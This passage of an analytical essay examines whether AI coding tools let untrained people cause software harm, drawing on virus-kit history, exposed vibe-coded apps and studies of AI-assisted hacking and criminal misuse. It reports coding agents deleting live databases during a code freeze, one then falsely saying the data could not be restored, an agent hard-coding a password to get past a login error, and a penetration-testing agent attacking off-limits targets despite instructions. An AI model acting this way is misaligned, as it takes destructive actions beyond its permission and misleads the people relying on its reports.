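The worm deleted nothing, but the flood of messages led some firms to shut down their email. Reports at the time estimated that hundreds of thousands to millions of computers were infected. At de Wit's trial, according to Cluley, American investigators could document only 55 incidents and $166,827 of damage, perhaps because firms were embarrassed to come forward. De Wit got 150 hours of community service. Pinsent Masons' *kournikova worm creator loses appeal* (2002) reports that he claimed to have posted the worm "without thinking" and to have meant no damage, and that the appeal court rejected this. If his account was even partly true, the kit made him able to make a worm before he had thought about the consequences.

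Established hackers contemptuously called people like him "script kiddies", or "skids". A script kiddie runs attack programs that other people wrote and doesn't need to understand the weaknesses those programs exploit. Hughes and colleagues describe some beginners who started with borrowed tools and gradually learned the craft, so the tools may also have increased the number of skilled attackers some years later.

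Many of the tools were hard to use, and sellers ended up helping customers set them up. Selling the tool and the help together then became more profitable, a model known as cybercrime as a service. One of its simplest products is the rented denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The customer no longer needs to run an attack program or control the computers that send the traffic. Other sellers specialise in one stage of a larger crime, such as getting into a company's network, so nobody has to be good at every stage. Some operations employ low-paid staff with almost no technical skill.

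### More attackers, and a few much worse attacks

Kits and services clearly increased the number of people who could attack a computer. When police closed the attack-rental site Webstresser in April 2018, Europol, the EU's police agency, said the site had more than 136,000 registered users and had launched 4 million attacks. Prices started at about €15 a month. Not every registered user will have attacked somebody, but there were far more of them than there were people in the small community of the 1980s. Hardly any of these customers built anything, though. Where somebody sells the finished product, people can cause harm without building it, so the number of people able to build a hazard is a poor measure of danger.

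The worst attacks seem to have come from people who didn't need a kit. ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected tens of millions of computers in May 2000 and overwrote people's files, was written by a computer-college dropout in Manila who could code. Mydoom, which in 2004 became the fastest-spreading email worm on record, seems to have been a paid job for senders of junk mail. Both did far more damage than de Wit's worm. Hughes and colleagues also note that new kinds of attack usually come from universities, security companies and governments rather than the criminal underground, and that criminals then adapt them. A kit could only reproduce what its maker already knew how to do, so kits made ordinary attacks more common, but only a few experts could build the most advanced ones.

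Attack services eventually made the worst attacks more damaging as well. In February 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the United States and exposed the data of about 190 million people. The attackers used ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) from a group that supplied it to outside partners for a share of the proceeds. This arrangement mostly amplifies what skilled people can already do, because it spares partners who can break into a large company from writing the ransomware and spares its developers from finding victims.

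The first premise, then, describes deliberate harm through software in the 1980s well. By the time AI systems could write code, it was false for common attacks but still largely true for the most sophisticated ones.

There is no comparable count of legitimate tools that did serious harm. Tens of millions of people built spreadsheets, a large share of the spreadsheets had errors, and a few of the errors were very costly. The size of the worst harm seems to have depended mainly on what an organisation connected to the spreadsheet.

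### Whether AI will go the same way

The earlier waves give some reason to think society will absorb this one too. People predicted disaster from virus kits, which turned out to be mostly a nuisance. Hughes and colleagues expect AI to intensify the existing trade in criminal services rather than break it up, and their account of how such trades grow helps explain why. Following earlier work by Anderson and colleagues, they list six things that shape a new kind of cybercrime: preconditions, barriers to entry, ways to scale up, bottlenecks, weak defences, and the point at which the market is full. Skill is mainly a barrier to entry. If the bottleneck is turning stolen data into money without getting caught, a tool that writes better code won't help much. Beginners also still have ready-made scripts as an alternative to AI.

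But society has only partly absorbed the harm from these tools. Antivirus companies, email providers and police forces spent decades and a great deal of money on it, and ransomware still closes hospitals. Most companies live with spreadsheet errors rather than adopt the heavy testing that Panko recommends. The record is also too short to rule out a risk that most people would find alarming. If each new wave of tools had a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe, five waves in a row would still pass without one about a third of the time.

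AI also differs from the earlier tools in two ways that affect the forecast. An attack kit produced variations on one product, and their similarities helped antivirus companies recognise them. An AI system writes each program on request, so two people who ask for the same thing can get quite different programs. AI users also aren't limited to the features a kit's maker thought to include, which was the main reason advanced attacks still required experts. How much more untrained people can build as a result depends on how good the models are, which can't be judged from the old kits.

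The earlier tools were also narrow: nobody could use a computer-virus kit to learn chemistry, or a spreadsheet to break into a bank. A general-purpose AI system can help with software, laboratory work and mechanical design, and the history of software attacks is a weak guide to the last two. People can rerun a failed program or copy a working one for free, which isn't true of a cultured pathogen or even a printed firearm. Physical hazards could therefore spread much more slowly, but they could also be harder to recover from, because a vaccine manufacturer can't send a fix to every customer overnight as an antivirus company can.

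A coding agent can also keep working on its own. People who rent an attack already hand over the whole job, but a criminal service depends on people who want to be paid, may cheat their customers and can be arrested. An agent does their work for the price of a subscription. However, companies run most of the strongest agents on their own computers, where they can refuse a request or close an account. The makers of virus kits had no such control over their customers, and neither do the developers of open-weight models.

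Finally, the earlier waves were slow. Twenty-seven years passed between Martin's book and the term "citizen developer", which gave companies time to set up IT departments, backups and rules about who could access which database. By contrast, Microsoft announced an app builder for ordinary office staff in the same year that Karpathy coined "vibe coding". Defenders also have AI and may move faster than before, but anyone who forecasts from the earlier waves is assuming that defenders will have about as much time to prepare.

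## Harm by mistake: insecure applications built by employees

Premise 4 is that some of the people who get AI building tools will make something harmful, on purpose or by mistake. The part about mistakes is easier to test, because security researchers can search the open web for mistakes and have found thousands. Few researchers have measured whether untrained builders make more of these mistakes than professionals do, or how many people have been harmed.

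### How an app can look finished and still be unsafe

People usually test an app by using it as they intended. The clerk from the meeting-room example books a room, sees the booking appear and reasonably decides that the app is finished. But most security flaws appear only when somebody does something she didn't plan for, and she has no reason to try that.

The simplest flaw is that the whole app is public, which is the default in some app-building tools. Search engines may then list it, and the app looks the same to the clerk whether it is public or private.

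Adding a login page doesn't necessarily fix this, because once an app has identified a visitor, it still has to check whether that person may read or change each record. Security specialists call a failure to do so broken access control. Suppose a clinic's app makes patients log in and shows each of them their own appointments. If the app never checks whose appointments it is sending, a patient with some technical knowledge may be able to read everyone else's, even though every screen looks right.

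An app can also expose passwords. It often needs a password or key to reach another service, such as the company's customer database. Part of a web app's code runs in the visitor's browser, and if the key is in that part, the app works just as well but every visitor receives the key.

Somebody in marketing usually doesn't know to ask about all this, as a trained developer would. Joel Margolis, a security researcher quoted by PPC Land (2026), says the tools "do what you ask them to do" and generally won't add security that nobody requested.

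*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers based on interviews and observed coding sessions, found that AI assistants also left out security measures for professionals unless asked to include them. Engineers traditionally thought about security while writing code, but those in the study tended to leave it until they reviewed the AI's work. Someone who vibe codes in the strict sense never reviews the code, so they don't have that later chance to consider security.

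The AI's advice can also be bad. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consultancy Thoughtworks asked its AI specialists to prepare a marketing employee's prototype for wider use. The prototype assembled videos from the company's brand material. The AI recommended making the file storage public, and when the specialists challenged this, it answered that every company does it. It offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. A person without security knowledge could easily have accepted its first answer. The AI also gave an automated account far more access than the task needed, which the team noticed before running the code. This is one company's anecdote, so it doesn't show how often AI gives such advice.

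OWASP's list of the ten main risks in citizen development includes misused permissions, leaked data and insecure settings. It also includes problems that appear only after release, such as apps the company has lost track of and apps that keep no record of who read which data.

### Low-code apps that left millions of records open

Organisations were publishing apps that exposed private data before AI could build them. *By Design* (2021), by the security company UpGuard, describes websites built with Power Apps, Microsoft's low-code platform, that let anybody read private records from their databases. UpGuard notified 47 organisations of exposures totalling 38 million records. The exposed data included records from Indiana's COVID-19 work covering about 750,000 people, and more than 250,000 records from J.B. Hunt, a trucking company, that contained what looked like US Social Security numbers.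 Microsoft had made the same mistake on its own sites, one of which exposed 332,000 contact records from its payroll service.

The cause was a data-sharing feature that ignored the site's access rules unless the builder switched them on. Microsoft warned about this in its documentation, but several government bodies told UpGuard that they had carried out security reviews and missed the problem. When UpGuard reported it in June 2021, Microsoft replied within days that the behaviour was "by design". By late August, Microsoft had decided to protect new sites by default.

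The number of people affected was probably well below 38 million. Indiana's two main lists held about 1.09 million records for 750,000 people, and other organisations' lists may overlap in the same way. UpGuard also counted the records strangers could have read, which may be far more than anyone did read. In Indiana, access logs showed that only UpGuard had accessed the data.

Citizen developers were probably not to blame either. Forrester's *Our Take On The Microsoft Power Apps Portals Data Leak* argues that IT teams introduced most, if not all, of these flaws. It gives three reasons. Many firms don't let ordinary staff create public sites on their low-code platforms. The exposed sites, such as a large carmaker's portal for its dealers, look like IT projects. And a non-technical employee would be unlikely to use the feature that leaked the data.

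None of these is a count of who built what, but the argument is persuasive, especially since some of Microsoft's own groups made the same mistake. If Forrester is right, the 38 million records are evidence of a bad default setting, with hardly any bearing on whether untrained builders are safe. Forrester still expects businesspeople to do no better than professional programmers, who often make security mistakes, and concludes that tools for citizen developers need secure defaults even more urgently.

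Better defaults did not end the problem on Microsoft's platform. Costello (2024) reports in *Microsoft Power Pages* that authorised testing alone found several million exposed records on websites made with a later version of the same product. Costello works for AppOmni, which sells tools for detecting such exposures. In the largest case he describes, a shared services provider for Britain's National Health Service was leaking information about more than 1.1 million NHS employees, including phone numbers and some home addresses. TechRepublic's *1.1 Million UK NHS Employee Records Exposed From Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration* confirms that the exposure has since been fixed.

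In 2021, builders had failed to switch on a protection. In nearly all of Costello's cases, somebody had given outsiders permission to read every row of a table, although Microsoft's software displays a warning icon beside that option. Costello thinks the organisations misunderstood how the permissions worked. For example, some sites let any member of the public register for an account, so permissions meant for insiders could apply to everyone. The warning isn't much help to a builder who thinks the account holders are colleagues.

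### The 2026 survey of AI-built apps

In May 2026, the Israeli security company RedAccess published the best-known search for exposed apps made with AI tools, covering Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the company found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web assets. In WIRED's account, about 5,000 of them had virtually no protection, and close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data.

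Journalists at Axios independently confirmed several cases. One app listed active clinical trials across the UK for a health company, another held a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers, and a third held a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. RedAccess also reported finding conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, and a couple's hotel and dinner reservations for a holiday in Belgium. PPC Land adds that a few apps would have let a visitor take over as administrator and, in some cases, remove the existing administrators.

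Dividing by 380,000 gives rates of about 1.3% for apps with virtually no protection and about 0.5% for apps that exposed private data, but both percentages are less reliable than they look.

Published accounts disagree about what the 5,000 were. Axios described them as containing sensitive corporate data. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, quoting WIRED, describes them as apps with almost no security, some of which let in anyone who signed in with any email address. But in an article that RedAccess contributed to The Hacker News (2026), the 5,000 are the assets that "looked corporate", and more than 2,000 of these held sensitive data without basic access controls. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* gives the same account as RedAccess.

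RedAccess's version is probably right, since it did the counting. On that version, the 1.3% is only the share of assets that seemed to belong to businesses, not a measure of security. The failure rate among business apps would then be about 40%, which is far more alarming than 0.5%. The 0.5% is the same on either version, but it averages business apps with a huge number of other things, many of which, like a restaurant's menu, had no need to be private. Netlify also hosts many ordinary websites by professional developers, so it isn't clear how many of the 380,000 assets beginners built.

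The total leaves out private apps, which ought to count as successes. It also leaves out apps that people host at their own web addresses. Dor Zvi, chief executive of RedAccess, thinks thousands more are exposed there.

Even a perfect count of AI-built apps couldn't show that AI makes matters worse. That would require the same kind of search on a similar set of professionally built apps, and RedAccess had no such comparison. At 0.5%, the AI-built apps would look rather good if 2% of professionals' small internal tools exposed private data, but ten times worse if only 0.05% did.

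WIRED also could not be certain that the data it saw in the apps was as real or as sensitive as it appeared. Wix, which owns Base44, said that anyone could easily fabricate an app that seems to contain real user data, and that two examples WIRED had shared with it looked like test sites or held AI-generated data. RedAccess says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed the exposures. Those cases and the handful that Axios checked are much firmer evidence than the estimate of 2,000. RedAccess also sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, so it benefits from a high estimate.

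The platforms mainly replied that users decide what is public. Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, said people could change an app's privacy setting "at any time with a single click". Lovable called an app's configuration the creator's responsibility, and Wix said that switching off Base44's access controls was a deliberate action. The companies also complained about how RedAccess approached them. According to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026), Replit had less than 24 hours' notice before RedAccess spoke to the media, while Lovable and Base44 said they never received the web addresses they needed to investigate.

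The complaint about notice seems fair. The reply about user choice is fair for people who know they are making a choice. But the researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and someone who doesn't know about the setting hasn't really made a choice. Zvi compares this to earlier leaks from Amazon's cloud storage, which many security specialists blamed partly on confusing defaults. Microsoft, too, at first treated the exposure of Power Apps records as its customers' mistake.

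Who is at fault matters little for premise 4. Employees using AI tools put private data on the open web by mistake, and in at least some cases outsiders found it. It is still largely unknown whether anyone other than researchers and journalists read the data, or whether any patient or customer was harmed as a result.

### When the agent deletes the data

Exposure isn't the only kind of accident. Because a coding agent runs commands, it can do damage before anything goes public.

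In July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a company that runs events and an online community for software businesses. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. The agent then generated messages wrongly stating that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, couldn't restore the data. He recovered it manually, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for undoing changes, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

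Those measures protected Replit's users, but other tools could still make the same kind of mistake. Less than two weeks before the RedAccess findings came out in 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a software company, along with its backups. It did this with a single command to the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Security Boulevard reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

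Lemkin had spent years in the software industry, and PocketOS sells software. Their experience didn't protect them, because the agents had enough access to destroy live data. An employee with less experience is probably less likely to notice that an agent has such access or to have a separate backup. But most employers don't let a marketing assistant delete the customer database, and an agent working through the assistant's account should have no more access than the assistant does.

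### How often AI-written apps have security flaws

The RedAccess team looked for apps that were already open, while Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined apps' code in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source apps made with Claude Code, a coding agent, or with Lovable. Each app had started with AI-written code, and AI accounted for at least 90% of both its lines and its saved changes. They then picked 200 at random from the web apps that were live online.

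AI systems audited each app four times. An AI agent then checked whether each suspected flaw was real, using harmless tests on the live site, and two researchers had to agree that an attacker could exploit it. The researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws this way. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. Broken access control was the most common type and affected 64% of the apps.

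This 91% is compatible with RedAccess's 0.5%. RedAccess counted private data that a visitor could read without hacking, while Deng and colleagues counted any flaw an attacker could exploit, even if nobody had exploited it and the app held nothing valuable.

The researchers also looked at how the flaws came about, and concluded that in 63% of cases the user, the AI or both had failed to recognise what security the app needed. In 23%, getting the app to work had taken priority over security. One agent, for example, dealt with a login error by adding another way in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. The remaining 14% happened because something was forgotten. One app's code contained a note to add password checking later, and the app went live without it. Anyone who read the code would have had a good chance of spotting the note.

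Small apps were not much safer. The 15 apps with up to 5,000 lines of code had nearly four times as many flaws per line as the largest apps, though they had fewer flaws each (about two, compared with about twelve). The clerk's booking app would probably be among these small apps.

Older studies of shorter pieces of code gave lower figures. Deng and colleagues cite one by Pearce and colleagues, which tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, on tasks chosen because they often lead to flaws. About 40% of the code it wrote had them. TechTarget reports 45% from Veracode, which sells software for finding such flaws. A complete app contains many pieces of code, so one would expect a higher rate for whole apps, just as a spreadsheet is more likely to contain an error than any one of its cells.

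The 91% figure may not hold for apps that employees build for work. The study doesn't record who the builders were, but people who publish documented code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, are probably more technical than the average office worker. Apps that employees make for work are also rarely open source. The apps in the study date from before June 2026, and newer models may do better. Deng and colleagues found that more careful prompts reduced the number of flaws, as did adding security instructions to the agent, but neither removed them all.

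The researchers also didn't audit any apps written by people. They cite OWASP's figures for web applications in general, 3.74% of which had broken access control, compared with 64% of the apps in their own sample. They warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, because these cover different sorts of software and come from different methods. The gap therefore doesn't show that AI makes this flaw seventeen times as common. Four AI audits per app, followed by a check of every suspected flaw, would probably find many flaws in human-written code too.

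### Whether trained developers do better

The best evidence on training comes from Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They hired freelance developers to build part of a small web app where users could register, log in and keep a list of links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. After they excluded people who had broken the rules on AI use, each group had 53 developers. They then scored the security of each working app from 0 to 5, with one point for each common flaw it avoided.

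All three groups did badly. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. Without AI, 40% of the working apps stored passwords insecurely, and 96% lacked protection against other websites acting as a logged-in user. With AI, about 19% stored passwords insecurely, but the other flaw was nearly as common.

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that Gemini made no difference. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, and the gap between paid Gemini and no AI narrowly missed significance. If anything, the AI helped. Programming experience did make a significant difference. The study reports in one place that about five extra years raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23%, and in another that they raised the odds by 43%, though either would be a modest gain for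 five years' work.

Paid Gemini seemed to help developers with no security background the most. Their average score was 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with the paid version, compared with 1.81 and 2.00 for developers with some security background. These subgroups had between 19 and 31 people, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. One possible explanation is that developers who knew less accepted more of the AI's suggestions, which were better than what they would have written themselves.

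Every participant had at least a year of development experience, though, and most developed software for a living. Other recent evidence also comes from professionals rather than novices. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but nobody produced a fully secure solution either way. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only a few mentioned it to Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure.

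Earlier experiments included students and had conflicting results. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a study by Perry and colleagues, which found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that AI raised the rate of security errors by no more than 10%. Both studies used models that are now long out of date. Perry's finding about false confidence may have held up better than the one about code quality, because a flaw that doesn't affect how an app behaves is as hard to notice as ever.

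None of these studies compares people who can't program with professionals on the same task, both using current AI tools. Such a trial would answer the question directly, and it would be fairly cheap and safe compared with the laboratory trials in biology. The professionals' own scores are low, so for now the evidence gives little support to the idea that professionals working alone and in a hurry write secure apps while beginners with AI write dangerous ones.

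But professionals in a company rarely work alone. As with spreadsheets, much of the protection probably comes from other people checking the work, and an employee who publishes an app in two clicks can skip those checks. The Thoughtworks prototype became safe to release because specialists saw it first. The government bodies that reviewed their Power Apps sites and found nothing wrong show that a review works only if the reviewer knows what to look for.

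The number of apps matters as well as the share that are unsafe. Deng and colleagues cite a report from Lovable of more than 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026. If 11% of those went live, as in their own collection, and 0.5% of the live ones exposed private data, as in the RedAccess survey, that would be about 55 such apps a day from one platform, or about 20,000 a year. Both percentages come from other samples, so the true number could be several times higher or lower, and some of the exposed data would matter little, such as holiday plans. But even if apps built by professionals leaked data just as often, there would be fewer leaks, because professionals would never have built most of these apps.

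## Harm on purpose in software: beginners, skilled attackers and AI

Accidental harm needs no special skill, but before AI could write code, a deliberate attack on a well-defended company usually took an expert or a team. AI will make little difference to victims if it only lets beginners build what they could already rent or copy, but if it lets them do what used to take an expert, premise 2 holds for the attacks that matter most. A third possibility is that AI may mainly help skilled attackers do more of what they already do.

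### A trial with 40 security testers

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses, a legal version of what criminal intruders do. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with experience of this work and matched them into 20 pairs, mainly on that experience. In each pair, one person chosen at random got a coding agent and the other worked without AI.

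Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical practice network, cut off from any real system. Experts checked each weakness participants reported and gave it 1 to 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once with nobody guiding it, which is the AI-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

| Result | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
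| Average number of confirmed weaknesses | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total off-limits actions | 505 | 8 | 73 |

People with AI found nearly three times as many weaknesses on average, and they beat their partners without AI in 18 of the 20 pairs. The extra findings included serious weaknesses, whose average number rose from 4.1 to 9.4. Still, the best individual score came from someone without AI, and the group without AI found 11 serious weaknesses that nobody with AI found.

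None of the 40 participants was a true novice. The researchers graded experience on four levels, and even the lowest, which applied to one person in each group, required practical work on testing projects. The trial therefore measured how much AI amplified people's existing skill at finding weaknesses.

Everybody broke into the outer part of the network, but only 3 people without AI reached the internal systems, compared with 13 with AI. If the two groups were equally able, about 10 of those 13 would have failed without AI. Those 10 could already hack, but AI let them carry out a harder kind of attack. Some of them might have managed it without AI if they had a week instead of eight hours, in which case AI only made them faster.

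The unguided run is the closest the study came to testing a beginner, because someone with no skill could in principle start the agent and wait. It scored far higher than the average tester without AI but never reached an internal system. The people who guided the agent, stepping in 1,131 times in total, must have added something. When one participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, he or she told it to search more widely, and it got into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. A third could tell from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to find out why.

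A beginner could also have told the agent to keep trying, but would probably not have noticed the delay. It's hard to know whether noticing the delay or telling the agent to continue helped more. The agent also ran alone only once, with one model. A stronger model might get inside without help.

Yu and colleagues mention two related studies. Basque and colleagues studied people who take software apart to see how it works, and found that the benefit of AI varied with expertise and that unreliable answers could cancel out the benefit. Tang and colleagues studied contestants in a live hacking competition, and found that security knowledge and skill with AI both affected how well people worked with AI. A more direct test of premise 2 would adapt Hong and colleagues' biology trial to hacking and recruit people with no security experience. The comparison group would need access to ready-made scripts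 as well as the web.

The trial also bears on accidental harm. Everyone had a list of permitted targets, but 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked something outside it. Four of them account for 87% of the 505 off-limits actions. Excluding those four and their partners, 11 of 16 people with AI still attacked something off-limits, compared with 2 of 16 without. In some cases the participant had told the agent to stay within the limits and it went outside them anyway. On a real network, a well-meaning tester could accidentally attack another company's systems this way.

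### What beginners get from AI on cybercrime forums

Hughes and colleagues studied how cybercriminals discuss AI with one another. They searched their collection of forum posts for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They later extended the period to 10 July 2026, raising the total to 175,290. They read about 3,200 of the original threads closely, and one researcher went through more than 20,000 others.

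People who could already program liked using AI for the dull parts of the job. One had tried ten scripts for sorting emails before ChatGPT produced one that worked the first time. Most of these success stories came from people's day jobs or hobbies. Those who wrote attack tools with AI reported similar benefits, such as spending less time looking up errors. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new weakness.

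Beginners got much less out of AI than skilled attackers did. One forum user warned that people who don't understand code "won't know what part of the code broke". More experienced users often mocked beginners who posted attack tools they had made with AI. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts, probably because a script in circulation has usually worked for somebody already, while AI-written code may need corrections that a beginner can't make.

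Some sellers advertised chatbots built for crime. These attracted a lot of excitement and many requests for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. When the apparent developers of one well-known product withdrew it, they admitted that it was little more than ChatGPT without restrictions. Chatbots are also a poor replacement for the company and sense of belonging that many newcomers want from the forums as much as knowledge.

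From January 2026, many forum users took up Claude for coding, as ordinary programmers did. They used it mainly for the general programming that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise. A typical poster announced a finished AI-built project, then complained that it made no money. AI had a larger effect on spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams, none of which depends on malicious software.

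Some users worried that relying on AI was eroding their skills. If they are right, AI could eventually reduce the number of expert attackers.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from forums anyone can join, which leaves out invitation-only groups. People who have found a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had given beginners real new abilities, somebody would have started selling guides and tools based on them, as happened with earlier techniques. This is a good reply for methods that people want to sell, but it's less convincing for someone with a grudge against one company or political party, who has nothing to sell and no reason to post.

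### What Anthropic saw in the accounts it banned

AI companies have different evidence because they can see what people type into their services. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of scores for the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage.

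The share of accounts with a score of medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers also checked whether more skilled people had higher scores. Because skill was itself part of the score, they took it out and compared it with the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

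If AI helped only skilled attackers, the relationship would probably be stronger, so this is some evidence for new entrants. But the way accounts were selected makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Anthropic first had to detect the activity, and the researchers then kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. An unskilled person who asked a few questions, got nowhere and left would probably not appear. Similarly, height is a huge advantage in basketball, but it predicts little about who scores most in a top professional league, because short players only get in if they are exceptionally good. The unskilled people among the 832 may be just as unrepresentative of unskilled people in general.

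The score measures how worrying an account is, and the researchers stress that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They added its components because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. In their example, an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack program while experimenting with a coding agent still gets a score, despite having no harmful intent. Someone who builds malware and never uses it also gets one. A beginner and an expert with the same score may therefore have done very different amounts of harm. Anthropic also had to judge people's skill from their activity, and any errors would tend to weaken the correlation.

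The rise from 33% to 56% may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Claude also improved during the year, so the same person making the same request could have received more help. The figures are shares of a selected group, so they don't show how many dangerous users there were in either period.

The researchers think part of the rise is real. In the second half of the year, they saw more people, including some with low or moderate skill, using Claude inside networks they had already entered. This was still uncommon over the full year. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one system to another within a victim's network, and their average score was 56, compared with 47 for all 832.

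One case, a spying campaign that broke into government and other important systems in several countries, had the maximum score of 100. Dozens of people with medium scores each used at least as many techniques as the group behind it. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out many stages of an attack by itself. Building that software took engineering skill, so the most dangerous use of AI in the data does not look like the work of beginners.

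### A ransomware seller and the cases of 2026

The best candidate for a new entrant is a ransomware seller based in the UK, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, with packages priced from $400 to $1,200. The software had features for avoiding detection, but the seller seemed unable to write its encryption or fix problems with the more complicated parts without Claude.

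If that impression is correct, AI enabled someone to sell ransomware they couldn't have written themselves. But Anthropic was judging from what the seller asked Claude to do, and a competent programmer may also hand all the work to Claude. The report gives no number of buyers or victims. Buyers could already get ransomware elsewhere, so a new seller doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks.

The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Within hours, people in several countries had tested or encountered the malware. For victims, there may be little difference between this developer and the UK seller.

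Anthropic also found North Korean workers who held programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They seemed unable to write basic code or professional emails without Claude, but their employers were apparently satisfied. Their work was ordinary programming, and they used AI every day. Like the forum evidence, this suggests that AI is most useful to criminals for tasks that legitimate programmers also do. But these workers got a lot out of AI with very little skill of their own, which fits the forum evidence less well.

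A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made a stronger claim, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and some of its cyber cases support the claim much better than others.

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of them. One break-in exposed about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. According to Anthropic, a campaign like this would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

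This is strong evidence that AI can replace a team, but much weaker evidence that it can replace expertise, because the report doesn't establish what the activist could do beforehand. The activist developed the attack with Claude's help, using a weakness that nobody had publicly documented. A beginner might have done that by following the model's suggestions, but so might an experienced programmer who wanted to save time.

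The attackers in another case weren't beginners. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, stole students' personal data from an education company, and in one month found more than a dozen possible new weaknesses in network equipment. Two computing students would once have needed years of practice to produce that much, so AI may have made them more capable. But they started with far more knowledge than most office workers.

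The report also covers criminals who seem to belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic thinks these people often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to AI. AI substituted for skill here, but the group had already carried out several large thefts, so it made existing criminals more productive. AI also made existing attackers more productive in a Russian spying operation that targeted more than 20 organisations and that Anthropic links to a known state-backed group.

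None of these cyber operations used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so people with access to stronger models might do more. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Readers can't tell from them how many people tried something similar and failed.

### A teenager in Japan and a gang in Seoul

Arrests add information that companies usually lack, such as a suspect's age, education and work history.

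Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old boy over the cancellation of about 46,800 accounts on Bandai Channel, a Japanese video service, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026). ChatGPT allegedly helped him write the program used in the attack, according to 楊's ETtoday article *15歲少年駭入萬代頻道！用ChatGPT攻擊...4.6萬會員遭強制退會* (2026). The operator had to suspend the whole service. The boy also obtained members' email addresses and nicknames, but police found no sign that they had been misused. He admitted the attack and said he had no grudge against the company.

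The boy had been teaching himself about computers since the fourth grade, so this may not be a case of AI letting a child do what only an expert could do before. According to 3DM's *日本15岁黑客落网！攻击万代频道退订4.6万用户* (2026), he found the weakness by studying the service and only then used ChatGPT to write the program. This sequence is uncertain because 3DM is a Chinese games site and the other reports don't describe it. If it's right, the boy did the hard part without AI. He might also have been able to write the program himself, since it mainly had to repeat the same action many times.

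3DM also reports that he did it simply because he could. As with Jan de Wit's worm, the tool may have mattered partly because it left him less time to reconsider.

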